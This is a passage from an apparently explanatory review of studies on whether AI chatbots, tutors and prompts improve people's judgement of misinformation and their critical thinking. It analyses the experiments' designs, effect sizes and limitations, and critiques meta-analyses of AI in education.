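The two falls in accuracy are easy to confuse. Jaidka and colleagues write that the chatbot made people more accurate while they could use it, but that their accuracy without it after four weeks was "below where it had started". The headline fall of 15.3 points compares tests that people took immediately after talking to the chatbot, so it does not show whether the loss lasts. When people came back after two weeks without the chatbot, their accuracy had fallen much less, and that fall may be due to chance. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 15.3 points (the same number as the headline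 figure by coincidence) to a gain of 1.7.

The test before each session is the better measure of lasting improvement in judgement, and it showed no sign of any. By week 4, participants had discussed eight items with an AI that was right about all of them, but they judged new items no better than at the start.

The study had no control group that did the same tasks without AI, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge, so they cannot say whether the chatbot caused either fall. By the third session, participants may have been bored, or tired after judging and discussing the first four items. The later items may also have been harder, since the researchers had only 49 to spread across the sessions, and this could have hidden a real gain in skill. The sample was also small and selective. Of the 105 people who enrolled, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks.

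The larger fall came almost entirely from fake items. According to the researchers' model, accuracy on fake items in the final stage fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. Participants therefore became worse at telling the two apart, at least during the final stage. If they had only become more trusting, they should also have recognised more of the real items.

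Participants may have learned so little partly because the conversations often contained no method to learn. In an example that Rani and colleagues reproduce, a participant is 60 per cent confident, correctly, that a picture of the World Economic Forum in Davos is fake. The chatbot describes the Forum's aims, its founder and some of its initiatives, and the participant ends up 75 per cent confident. The chatbot never mentions a flaw in the picture or a way to check where it came from.

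Another reason may be that the chatbot relied on searching the web and participants could not do the same. In a small trial run, the final version judged every item correctly when it could search, but only 43 per cent when it could not. According to its instructions, users could not look anything up. If that also applied to the tests, participants who had learned to compare news sources could not do so there. Some participants thought they had learned this. One said at the start that the AI had taught them nothing, and four weeks later that it had taught them to cross-check credible sources. The tests could not measure whether this person now checks sources at home.

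### One week after a Socratic conversation

A chatbot that sets out to persuade people may be a poor teacher, so the trial by Jaidka and colleagues, whose chatbot led users through a Socratic dialogue, is a useful comparison. They randomly assigned 4,282 people in the United States, India and Singapore to four groups. One discussed false captions with the chatbot, another read a written fact-check, a third saw only links to sources, and the control group read unrelated news. The main comparison, between the chatbot and control groups, involves about 2,200 people.

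The dialogue had five steps. In the first four, the chatbot asked whether the picture matched the claim, whether the evidence matched the claim, where the claim came from, and how good the surrounding evidence was. In the fifth, it summarised the findings and gave a verdict.

Immediately afterwards, on the 1 to 5 discernment scale described earlier, the chatbot group averaged 3.27 and the control group 3.21. The effect size *d*, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, was 0.097 (p = .023). This would put the average chatbot user ahead of about 54 per cent of the control group, a very small gain given that the chatbot had just discussed the claims with its users.

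The groups that saw the written fact-check or the links did not differ reliably from the control group. But the written fact-check group scored 3.23, only slightly lower than the dialogue group, so this doesn't show that the dialogue worked better than the text. The dialogue, the written fact-check and the links all made people less willing to share false claims, by almost the same amount (*d* between −0.11 and −0.12).

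#### Measuring change against a control group

About half the participants came back a week later and judged claims without help. Their scores from the two sessions are hard to compare directly because some of the claims were different. The control groups had received no help in either session, yet the researchers estimate that their average score rose by 0.32 points in Singapore and fell by 0.08 in the United States.

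Jaidka and colleagues calculated the relative change by subtracting the control group's change from the chatbot group's, a method called *difference-in-differences*. For example, if the control group in Singapore gained 0.32 points and the chatbot group gained 0.22, the relative change would be −0.10, even though both groups scored higher than before. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the chatbot. Random assignment makes this plausible, although the people who came back may have differed between groups.

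Across the three countries, the relative change for the chatbot group was −0.100 (p = .090), measured in points on the five-point scale, not in standard deviations. Jaidka and colleagues describe this as a decline and suggest that the chatbot may even have made people slightly worse at judging new claims. But they measured the change from a score that the chatbot had just raised, so losing that benefit alone would have produced a relative change of about −0.06.

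| Format | Lead over control group at once | Relative change after a week | Approximate lead after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Written fact-check | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Chatbot | +0.06 | −0.10 | −0.04 |

The last column adds the other two. It is approximate because the first column covers all participants and the second covers only those who came back. By this estimate, the chatbot group ended up about 0.04 points behind the control group. The margin of error for the relative change alone is about 0.12 points in either direction, so the trial provides little evidence of harm.

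Its evidence against a lasting benefit is firmer. Even at the most favourable end of that margin, the chatbot group would have kept a lead of only about 0.08 points. Jaidka and colleagues also stress that the most interactive format's lead shrank the most. However, that format had the largest lead to lose, so its lead would have shrunk the most even if the benefits of every format had worn off completely.

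It is also unclear how many of the test claims were true. If most were false, a chatbot that briefly made people more suspicious would produce a small gain and then a decline, without changing their ability to tell true claims from false ones.

#### Conflicting results from three countries

The results differed by country. In India, the relative change for the chatbot group was −0.163 (p = .075), and it was similar for new and repeated claims. In Singapore it was −0.145 (p = .24), but only scores on repeated claims fell, while scores on new ones rose slightly. In the United States it was almost zero (−0.007, p = .94). The result in India would therefore suggest damage to a general skill, while the result in Singapore would suggest that a correction did not last. The result in the United States would suggest neither.

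A further test later in the second session also gave mixed results. Among participants who had used the chatbot a week earlier, those in India again did somewhat worse than the control group (p = .086), those in Singapore did about the same, and those in the United States did better (p = .064).

Jaidka and colleagues treat the combined estimate as their main result. As further evidence of a decline, they cite a second analysis of the Indian data, which took as its baseline only the last false claim each person judged in the first session and found a much larger relative change of −0.528 (p = .0008). Chance is unlikely to explain this result, even though the researchers report fifteen estimates across the three countries. But a single false claim is a poor baseline for a test of discernment. The links and written fact-check groups in India also declined by about a quarter of a point each on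 this measure, although neither decline was significant. Part of the fall may therefore come from the choice of baseline.

The researchers argue that this result is trustworthy because the test had 92 per cent statistical power, meaning a 92 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. However, they calculated the power from the effect they observed. Power calculated this way is always high when the p-value is low, so it adds no new evidence.

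An interaction test found no reliable evidence that the effects differed between countries (p = .77), although it may have missed real differences because each country's sample was small for detecting them. Still, the result is a reason to rely on the combined estimate of −0.100 rather than on the most striking result from a single country.

#### How much dialogue there was

The trial is also a weak test of what a good Socratic dialogue could teach, because many participants seem to have engaged little with theirs. Conversations averaged between three and four messages (12,912 messages in 3,823 conversations), too few for most people to have worked through all five steps. In Singapore, participants typically spent less than a minute on the fact-checking page.

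Participants could also get through the dialogue without reasoning. In a conversation about the Amish photograph, the chatbot asked an American participant to describe the picture. The participant replied, "I believe that was a good topic." The chatbot moved on and eventually pointed out that the place and year in the caption were wrong, so the participant watched it check the claim without practising how to do so.

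Jaidka and colleagues found a much smaller immediate effect than Costello and colleagues did, perhaps also because the participants in their three-country trial discussed captions that the researchers had chosen. The conspiracy believers in Costello and colleagues' study discussed something they cared about, and the AI answered the reasons they had given.

### Less success straight after the AI is removed

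The sharp fall that Rani and colleagues found straight after the conversations might come from a temporary loss of effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens just after AI help ends, in three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. Two experiments used fraction problems, and the third used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American university entrance test.

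In each experiment, one group worked with GPT-5 in a sidebar and the other worked alone. The AI already had the solution to every fraction problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and both groups tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem without losing pay, and Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign that people had given up.

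| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but participants with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more of the weaker participants may have stayed in the AI group.

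In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues instead selected people with a short test before anyone had used the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, though it was still statistically significant (p = .019). The difference in skipping could now be due to chance (p = .239). Both gaps were significant in the reading experiment, but that experiment was much smaller, and the researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. The evidence that people solve fewer problems after using AI is stronger than the evidence that they give up more often.

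The word "hurts" in the paper's title needs care, because the AI group may have missed some practice without losing any ability they had before. The control group spent the first part of the experiment practising, while most of the AI group collected answers. Missing practice is still a loss for a student, especially if it happens every day.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people may also lose motivation, because once an AI has solved several problems in seconds, working through the next one alone may feel unusually slow and tiring. They tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. The study of news pictures provides weak evidence that it may not last long. Accuracy fell less in the tests before each session than in those straight after people used the AI, and Rani and colleagues take this as a sign that people partly recovered between sessions.

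Neither study is enough to fully answer the question for critical thinking. Solving fractions has little to do with judging whether a claim is true. The reading questions come closer because they require people to understand a text, but the test writer had already decided the correct answer to each one.

### Asking for hints instead of answers

Designers of Socratic assistants hope that people will keep more of their skill if an AI helps them think instead of giving them the answer. Liu and colleagues asked participants in the second fractions experiment how they had used the AI, and the results at first seem to support this hope.

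| How people used the AI | Number of people | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked the AI for hints solved significantly more problems than those who asked for answers (p = .025), and they skipped fewer. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

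People who had the AI but didn't use it solved 12 percentage points more of the problems than the control group, even though both groups worked without help. Having an unused AI in the sidebar is unlikely to have improved their skills. More probably, people who were already good at fractions, or wanted to work them out themselves, chose not to use it. Those who asked only for hints may also have been more able or more motivated than those who asked for answers. The groups had similar scores on the initial test, but it had only three easy problems, so it could not detect small differences in ability.

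People who used hints did no better than the control group, who solved 77 per cent of the problems, so at best the hints protected them from a loss.

A trial that randomly assigns people to hints or answers would be more convincing. Liu and colleagues cite one that Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. The students later did worse without it, but a tutoring version that supported them in stages partly prevented the harm. This fits the idea that hints are less harmful than answers. Neither this trial nor the fractions experiment is evidence that an AI makes people better at judging information.

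The study of news pictures contains a similar clue. Rani and colleagues used an AI model to label the chatbot's strategies, such as asking guiding questions or pointing out flaws in a picture, and correlated each strategy with accuracy on fake items. Guiding questions went with slightly lower accuracy while the AI was present (r = −0.18), but with higher accuracy on new items afterwards (r = 0.29, p = .047). One would expect this if the questions made the task harder at first but taught people something.

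The result is only exploratory, however. The researchers examined 21 strategies at three points in the session, which allows up to 63 correlations for fake items alone. About three of these would fall below p = .05 by chance, and this result, at p = .047, is only just below that threshold. The reported percentages also imply that the correlations were calculated from 48 data points. It is unclear what these are, since the study had 67 participants and thousands of messages.

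A more serious problem is that guiding questions correlated even more strongly with accuracy *before* the AI conversation (r = 0.46). Questions cannot improve a judgement that someone has already made. Rani and colleagues suggest that questions in earlier sessions may have helped in later ones. It is at least as likely that the chatbot asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes.

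The same caution applies to the less encouraging correlations. Arguing against the user as a devil's advocate was strongly correlated with lower accuracy during the conversation (r = −0.56), but the chatbot did this in only 6 of the 48 cases. Asking people how confident they were was correlated with lower accuracy afterwards (r = −0.42). These strategies might confuse people, or the chatbot might have used them more with people who were already struggling. To find out, an experiment would have to vary the chatbot's strategies at random.

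### What stronger models could change

These experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B. AI companies have since released much stronger models, but greater accuracy alone would probably not have changed how participants performed unaided. Rani and colleagues removed the six news items that GPT-4o had misjudged, and Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the solutions to the fraction problems. Participants in both studies therefore had an assistant that was almost always right on their tasks, yet they showed no gain once it was removed.

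Stronger models may well be better at correcting beliefs. In the two experiments by Costello and colleagues, belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10.9 points with GPT-4 and by 14.6 with GPT-5.2. The newer model may not be the cause of the difference, because the experiments recruited different people and used somewhat different procedures. Even if it is, the larger drop was in the beliefs people discussed, so it doesn't show how well they would judge other beliefs.

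The dialogue has the clearest room for improvement. The chatbot in the three-country trial followed a rigid script, and one participant complained that it "just keeps saying the same thing". Another objected to waiting two minutes for a reply. A better model could detect when someone has not answered the question, try a simpler one, and give the person time to find the mismatch between caption and picture before pointing it out.

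A better model could also adjust its help as the user improves. Jaidka and colleagues propose a chatbot that demonstrates the whole checking procedure once, then gradually leaves out steps over several claims so users have to supply them. They also recommend spacing this practice over time. None of the experiments described here tested such a design.

People who judge a claim without an assistant have to rely on what they remember, and a more reliable assistant gives them less reason to practise. Liu and colleagues say it is an open question whether a Socratic AI could keep the benefits of assistance without making people less persistent. They doubt that Socratic features alone would be enough, because people would still be tempted to let an AI do the work.

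## Tools built to teach a method of evaluation

An assistant can correct a reader's verdict on the streetlight post without teaching the general rule behind the correction, which is to compare a place that changed something with similar places that did not. Some researchers have built tools that teach such rules and use individual claims only as exercises. These tools teach methods such as recognising fallacies (persuasive arguments with faulty reasoning), resisting manipulation and reasoning about causes. Such a tool succeeds only if people can apply the method to new claims.

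### Practice, feedback and the withdrawal of help

Suppose a tutor is teaching the rule about comparisons. It starts with the claim that a school's exam results rose because the school introduced uniforms. The tutor itself names the supposed cause, lists other things that might have raised the results, and looks up schools without uniforms. The second claim is that a vitamin pill ended someone's winter colds. This time the tutor lists the other possible causes, and the learner has to find a comparison. For a third claim, the tutor only asks what the learner would check. For a fourth, it says nothing until the learner reaches a verdict, and then comments on the reasoning. Teachers call this temporary help *scaffolding* and its gradual withdrawal *fading*.

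Varied examples matter because someone who has only seen the rule applied to streetlights may not notice that it also applies to vitamins. Practice helps people remember the steps. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people learn more by recalling information than by rereading it. Feedback keeps a learner from practising a mistake, such as comparing the school with a much richer one. Withdrawing help makes the exercise more like ordinary life, where nobody is there to ask what else changed. It also shows whether the learner can do a step alone.

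A single guided check offers one example and very little practice, so the poor results of brief conversations, as in the three-country chatbot trial, don't show that a longer course would fail. But it is hard to judge when a tutor should stop helping. Learners may become dependent if the help never ends, but stopping too early may leave a beginner guessing. Eleftheriou and colleagues also cite evidence that people who have to discover answers for themselves learn well only with guidance.

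Zahra and colleagues cite meta-analyses of ordinary teaching in which students made measurable gains in critical thinking when teachers taught it explicitly and mentored them in arguing and justifying their views. The same research suggests that the gains carry over to other subjects only if teachers plan for this. None of the AI tools described here uses fading, which means withdrawing help on a planned schedule over several claims, so the studies of them do not test it directly.

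### A tutor for logical fallacies

*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) presents LFTutor, a chatbot that debates with people about faulty arguments from American presidential debates. It uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, which divides an argument into a *claim*, the evidence for it (the *grounds*), and the *warrant*, an often unspoken assumption that connects the evidence to the claim.

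Shi and colleagues illustrate the task with the argument that Person A is a poor candidate because a friend of A was involved in scandals. The claim is that A is unsuitable, the grounds are the friend's scandals, and the warrant is that a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate. The grounds may well be true. The flaw is in the warrant, so checking the facts about the friend would not reveal it.

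The tutor first objects that the friend's scandals are not evidence about A's qualifications. The learner answers that the two are close, so a bad friend must have influenced A. The tutor then asks for examples in which the friend's actions directly harmed A's performance. This question targets the warrant, because the learner has assumed an influence without showing one. The learner replies that news reports once described A as fit for office, but that A's own problems came to light after the friend's scandals.

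This reply is better because it finally offers evidence about A, but it also changes the argument. If A has problems of their own, those problems count against A directly, and the friend is irrelevant. The order of events also doesn't show that the friend caused them. A good tutor would help the learner notice both points, because they apply to many other arguments.

LFTutor produces each reply in four steps. First, it compares the learner's message with a stored list of disagreements, and asks for a new argument if the learner is only repeating an old one. Second, it identifies what the message lacks. Third, it selects one kind of reply in a fixed order of priority. It explains the flaw if the learner asks for clarification, requests evidence if there is none, questions the assumption if the evidence doesn't support the claim, and offers a rebuttal if the argument is complete but wrong.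 Fourth, a second AI model checks that the reply follows the chosen strategy.

The procedure is meant to correct weaknesses that ordinary chatbots showed as debating teachers in a pilot study with simulated conversations. The chatbot merely repeated the student's points in 60 per cent of the conversations, and in 53 per cent it never explicitly challenged the student. In 90 per cent, its only strategy was to recommend considering the broader context.

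The main evaluation also used simulated students, with GPT-4o playing people who defended a fallacy. Each tutor had 1,000 conversations, which another AI model checked for eight teaching faults. On average, LFTutor avoided a given fault in 84.5 per cent of conversations, compared with 61.5 per cent for a chatbot instructed to avoid the faults and 31.2 per cent for a plain chatbot. LFTutor did worst on guidance. In more than half of its conversations, it mostly followed the student instead of leading.

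Shi and colleagues then asked 20 people to debate with both LFTutor and the plain chatbot, for five to ten rounds each. Participants rated LFTutor as more helpful for understanding fallacies (4.15 vs. 3.35 on a five-point scale, p = .01). They did not try the chatbot with the extra instructions, so their ratings do not show whether the four-step procedure is better than a well-written prompt.

An AI model and the people who were taught judged the quality of the teaching, but these results don't show that anyone learned to recognise fallacies in new arguments.

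LFTutor treats every passage as faulty, and the evaluation counts any change in the tutor's position as an error. This stops a persistent learner from talking the tutor out of a correct point, but it gives learners no practice in recognising a good argument. For example, scandals involving a candidate's friend are relevant if the candidate helped to cover them up, but someone who has only learned to spot attacks on a person's character might dismiss that argument too.

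### Rehearsing an answer to misinformation

Teaching people to resist manipulation often relies on *inoculation theory*, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s. Like a vaccine, the method exposes people to a weak version of a misleading argument, which they practise refuting so that a stronger version later has less effect on them. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot version called MindFort in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*. The chatbot first poses as someone who believes a misconception, then helps the user refute it.

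In a lesson on dental hygiene, the misconception was that daily brushing damages tooth enamel. One participant answered that it depends on the toothpaste. Without confirming this, the chatbot asked how the participant could find out which toothpastes are abrasive. The participant reported that some whitening toothpastes contain abrasives that could damage enamel. The chatbot praised the research and added that regular brushing was still important.

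The participant had to look something up and made a useful distinction between products. But the finding partly supported the misconception, and the chatbot told the participant that people should keep brushing instead of asking them to weigh the possible damage against the benefits, which was the hardest part of the evaluation.

Every participant tried every treatment (a within-subject design). Each person completed four lessons, on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, protecting nature, and dental hygiene. In one lesson they talked to the chatbot, in another they researched four misconceptions and wrote refutations, in a third they read an essay supporting the true belief, and in the fourth they received no treatment. The researchers varied which treatment went with which topic.

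Szabó and colleagues recruited 65 people and analysed the results of 61. In every lesson, participants rated their certainty about a true statement on a 15-point scale before and after the treatment. They then immediately read a persuasive but misleading essay against the statement and rated their certainty again.

| Treatment | Change in certainty after the misleading essay | Change over the whole lesson |
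|---|---|---|
| None | −2.18 | −2.23 |
| Reading | −1.80 | −0.54 |
| Writing | −1.62 | −1.64 |
| Chatbot | −0.50 | −1.35 |

In the first column, people's certainty fell much less after talking to the chatbot than after no treatment (p = .001). The chatbot did not differ significantly from reading (p = .07) or writing (p = .08), and a test of all four conditions together was not significant either (p = .09).

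The second column shows a different pattern, with the smallest loss after reading. The columns should nearly agree, because average certainty changed by no more than about a third of a point before people read the misleading essay. They probably differ because Szabó and colleagues excluded unusually large changes as outliers before their analysis. If most people barely change their minds, this rule excludes the large losses of certainty that the experiment is meant to detect. The chatbot's results by topic support this explanation. Average certainty fell by 3.17 points for exercise, 2.58 for binge drinking and 0.29 for nature, and did not change for dental hygiene. If each topic counts equally, the average fall is about 1.5 points, three times the figure in the first column.

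The result is also less favourable in a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and topics. The chatbot reduced the loss of certainty by an estimated 0.32 points compared with no treatment, which could easily be due to chance (p = .393). The estimate for reading was slightly higher, at 0.45 points (p = .242).

Szabó and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the chatbot did better than reading (p = .004) and writing (p = .033) once they controlled for how easily each person is swayed. They did this by subtracting each person's result for no treatment from the same person's result for each treatment. But this adjustment should make no difference to a comparison between two treatments, because it subtracts the same number from both. If a person lost one point after the chatbot and two after reading, the gap is one point with or without the adjustment. The change in the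 p-values therefore probably reflects which results the researchers excluded, and it is poor evidence that the chatbot works better than writing an essay.

Even a clear advantage would not have shown transfer, because the misleading essay used the same misconceptions that participants had just practised refuting. Participants also read the essay without delay. Szabó and colleagues note that inoculation usually has a stronger effect after some time, so a delayed test might have been more favourable. The study also measured certainty about a statement that most participants already believed, so someone who ignored every argument would have scored perfectly.

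### From one puzzle to a whole semester

Eleftheriou and colleagues compared an ordinary chatbot with Deep3, a system that included three versions designed to make students think. The first asked users to explain its answer in their own words. The second presented counterarguments and plausible wrong answers. The third offered step-by-step guidance, and gave the full solution only if the user had attempted the problem and then pressed a button to request it.

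The 85 participants, mostly students at European universities, were each randomly assigned to one chatbot. They used it to learn about an academic concept and to solve a logic puzzle with coins and a balance scale. After each task they answered an open question, and a researcher graded their answers.

On the puzzle, people with step-by-step guidance did much better than those with the ordinary chatbot (d = 1.14, p = .002), who averaged 1.40 out of 4. The other two versions also did better than the ordinary chatbot, but these differences could be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons. On the academic concept, no version was reliably better than the ordinary chatbot. The version that asked for explanations came closest, with an average of 2.36 out of 3 against the ordinary chatbot's 1.90 (p = .073).

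Users of the ordinary chatbot also seemed to overestimate what they had learned. They rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but had the lowest grades. People who had to explain the answer back rated theirs at 4.32 and had the highest grades. Having to explain something may show people what they don't understand.

It is unclear which feature of the guided version helped. The ordinary chatbot gave one long answer, while the Deep3 versions kept their replies to a paragraph or two and offered summaries and quizzes. Most users of the guided version never pressed its hint or solution buttons. If the guidance made the difference, it was probably because the guided version refused direct requests for the answer and pointed to the next step.

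The grades measure how well people did on material they had just discussed with the AI. One participant predicted that in a future exam you would "think back to your process with the bot". A second puzzle without the chatbot could have tested whether this kind of transfer happens. Eleftheriou and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people keep what they learned once they no longer have the AI.

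Students in the thinking-partner pilot by Zahra and colleagues got far more practice, with weekly classes and seven assignments over a semester. They earned marks for how well they used ChatGPT as a partner, and teachers began rehearsing the process in class when they saw that students were not adopting it on their own. Yet the mix of messages students sent hardly changed during the semester. If the method had become a habit, the share of conceptual questions would probably have grown, and students would have made fewer general requests to improve a piece of work.

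The closest measure of resistance to manipulation was students' ratings of how well they recognise and resist persuasion by AI. These rose only slightly, from 25.4 to 25.9 out of 30, but they were high from the start, which left little room for improvement.

The Watson-Glaser test measures reasoning outside the statistics course, so it tests whether what students learned there transfers. This small pilot found no reliable change in scores.

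### Causal reasoning and ChatGPT as separate treatments

Stronger evidence that people can carry a method over to new material comes from a trial in which the training did not use AI at all. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), a team from Bocconi University in Milan, OpenAI and other institutions, studied 1,053 first-year students of economics, management and finance. They randomly assigned whole classes to one of four groups, a design known as *two by two*:

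| | No ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning training | 249 students | 197 students |
| Reasoning training | 256 students | 351 students |

The training was a short game with 12 questions about policies in an imaginary city. Worked examples showed students how to think about cause and effect, build a coherent chain of steps, explain why a cause would have its effect, and say when a claim would be false. Students then practised on questions with two possible answers and got an explanation after each question. The groups without training answered the same questions but received no examples or feedback.

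All students then wrote a short recommendation on how to make alumni more aware of the university's merchandise and more likely to buy it. Trained raters, who did not know which group each student was in, scored each text from 1 to 5.

Access to ChatGPT raised the score by 0.86 points, from an estimated 2.09 in the group with neither treatment. It also brought the recommendations closer to those of three experts (a marketing professor, a manager of the university shop and a former student). The reasoning training did not improve the scores and may have lowered them slightly.

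The training did change how students reasoned. Trained students explained more often why an idea should work (by about 0.55 standard deviations) and when it might fail (by 0.85). Their recommendations contained a wider range of ideas and differed more from those of other students. Students with access to ChatGPT still showed these benefits, so they apparently kept using the method even though they could have left the task to the AI.

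Asirvatham and colleagues attribute the lack of higher scores to the marking scheme, which rewarded familiar marketing measures. Recommendations tended to score lower if they explained mechanisms, named conditions for failure or contained unusual ideas. However, a wider range of ideas is not necessarily better, and the trial did not separately measure whether the unusual ones would have worked.

In this trial, ChatGPT was an ordinary assistant with no special instructions to question the students, and the training was a separate game. The trial therefore does not test an assistant that prompts people to evaluate information. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), a summary of the trial, describes the training as "unrelated to AI". An AI tutor could provide the same kind of examples, practice and feedback, but the trial does not show how well that would work.

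The study shows short-term transfer, since students learned the method with city policies and used it on a marketing problem. But just before they wrote, the trained groups were reminded to use the skills from the game. An AI model then measured their reasoning by looking for explicit statements of mechanisms and conditions. Some students may have added such statements because the training had just told them to, without thinking much harder about the problem. The researchers also assigned only 13 classes to the groups, so differences between classes may account for part of the results. They did not test the students again later, or ask them to judge whether other people's causal claims were true.

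The studies of these tools and of the reasoning game differ most in what they tested:

| Tool or training | Main outcome | Material in the test | Delay | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFTutor | Ratings of the tutor | No learning test | None | Self-report |
| MindFort | Certainty about a true statement | Same misconceptions | None | Self-report on trained material |
| Deep3 | Graded answers | Same concept and puzzle | None | Performance on trained material |
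| Thinking partner | Self-ratings and a reasoning test | Partly new | End of semester | Self-reported gains, no reliable transfer |
| Causal-reasoning game | Reasoning in a written text | New topic | Same session | Short-term transfer after a reminder |

### Meta-analyses of AI in education

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies to estimate an average effect, report that AI improves students' critical or "higher-order" thinking. They usually give the effect as Hedges' *g*, which is almost the same as *d* but corrects for small samples. These averages look much more encouraging than the individual studies above, but they are hard to rely on.

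The best-known example, a 2025 meta-analysis by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan, was retracted on 22 April 2026 (*Retraction Note*, 2026). It combined 51 studies of ChatGPT and reported a large effect on learning performance (g = 0.867) and a moderate one on higher-order thinking (g = 0.457). A critique, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, raised serious concerns about its quality and validity. According to NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, the journal's editor cited discrepancies that undermined confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. The figures still circulate; for example, Eleftheriou and colleagues cite them as background for Deep3.

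*Fostering Higher-Order Thinking with Generative AI*, a conference paper from April 2026, combines 24 studies and finds an average effect of g = 0.636. *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning* covers 69 studies from 2022 to 2024 and reports gains in "higher-order thinking propensities", which sound more like dispositions than skills. Neither meta-analysis is known to have been retracted. Their summaries do not give the number of studies that tested students without AI, and the number is also unclear for Wang and Fan's meta-analysis, so the averages may mix assisted with unaided performance.

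In the Bocconi trial, students with ChatGPT wrote recommendations whose logic was about 0.45 standard deviations more coherent. A meta-analysis could count this as an improvement in reasoning, although nobody tested these students without ChatGPT. Asirvatham and colleagues themselves say that they cannot tell whether the students learned anything lasting from ChatGPT or only got a better text.

The problems extend beyond one retracted paper. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 meta-analyses of AI in education. All had positive findings, but the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed. *Why This AI Meta-Analysis Tells Us Less Than It Seems* (Pedro, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in a leading journal that relied on many studies of questionable quality. Combining weak studies makes the average more precise but does not remove errors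 they share, such as testing students while they still have the AI.

In *Cognitive Crutch or Cognitive Coach*, a review of AI and critical thinking in universities, Toha and Bernroider (2026) add that studies rarely measure directly how AI affects students' thinking, for example by recording whether students verify its answers. They recommend that future studies measure these processes and test for transfer.

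## Need for cognition: whether people who enjoy thinking gain more

An average gain can hide large differences between people. If a prompt raises accuracy by five points on average, everyone may have gained five points, or half the users may have gained ten and the rest nothing. Need for cognition is an obvious possible explanation for such differences, but it could be argued that people who enjoy thinking would gain more than others or that they would gain less.

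Suppose an assistant asks two readers of the streetlight post what else changed that year. One enjoys thinking and looks up crime in other towns, while the other types "nothing" and moves on. If most people behave like these two, prompts mainly help people high in need for cognition. But the reader who enjoys thinking might have asked the same question anyway, in which case the prompt added nothing. The other reader would never have asked it, and even a few seconds of thought before typing "nothing" might have been enough to see the problem. In that case, people low in need for cognition gain more.

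Both predictions could be right, depending on whether users can ignore the prompt. An optional question favours people who are willing to think about it, but a required step may matter most to those who would otherwise have skipped it.

### The food-replacement experiment

The claim that cognitive forcing helps people high in need for cognition more comes from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed American adults pictures of meals and asked them to reduce the carbohydrates in each. Participants first had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from a second list. Someone guessing would get the first step right about 10 per cent of the time and both steps right about 1 per cent of the time.

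The researchers designed a simulated AI to give wrong advice on a quarter of the questions. When it was wrong, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. For a plate of chicken, rice and broccoli, for example, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli.

In two of the designs, participants saw the advice immediately, with estimates of how much each replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. One of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three other designs used cognitive forcing:

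- *On demand*: participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- *Update*: participants answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- *Wait*: participants had to wait 30 seconds for the advice.

In a sixth design, participants had no AI. The analysis covers 199 people, who each used two designs picked at random from nine. Because the researchers did not report results for three exploratory designs, many people contributed results from only one of the six described here. Each design included only three questions on which the AI was wrong.

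When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time with forcing, compared with 8 per cent when they saw the advice and explanation immediately. They got both steps right 9 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent. But people without any AI did better than both groups on the same questions, finding the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time and getting both steps right 18 per cent of the time.

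Across all questions, people got both steps right 33 per cent of the time with forcing and 35 per cent without it, a difference that was not significant. Judging from these figures, forcing may have lowered success slightly when the AI was right, from about 46 to 41 per cent. Forcing therefore undid some of the harm from bad advice but did not make people more accurate overall. The experiment measured only how well people did with the AI's help.

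### Results for the high and low groups

Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition with four questions and split participants at the median score. The table shows the results for questions the AI got wrong.

| Outcome | High group, immediate advice | High group, forcing | Low group, immediate advice | Low group, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Right ingredient found | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
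| AI's wrong ingredient chosen | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

The researchers concluded that forcing helped people high in need for cognition more than people low in it. They worried that it could widen an existing gap, because the high group already did better on the task overall.

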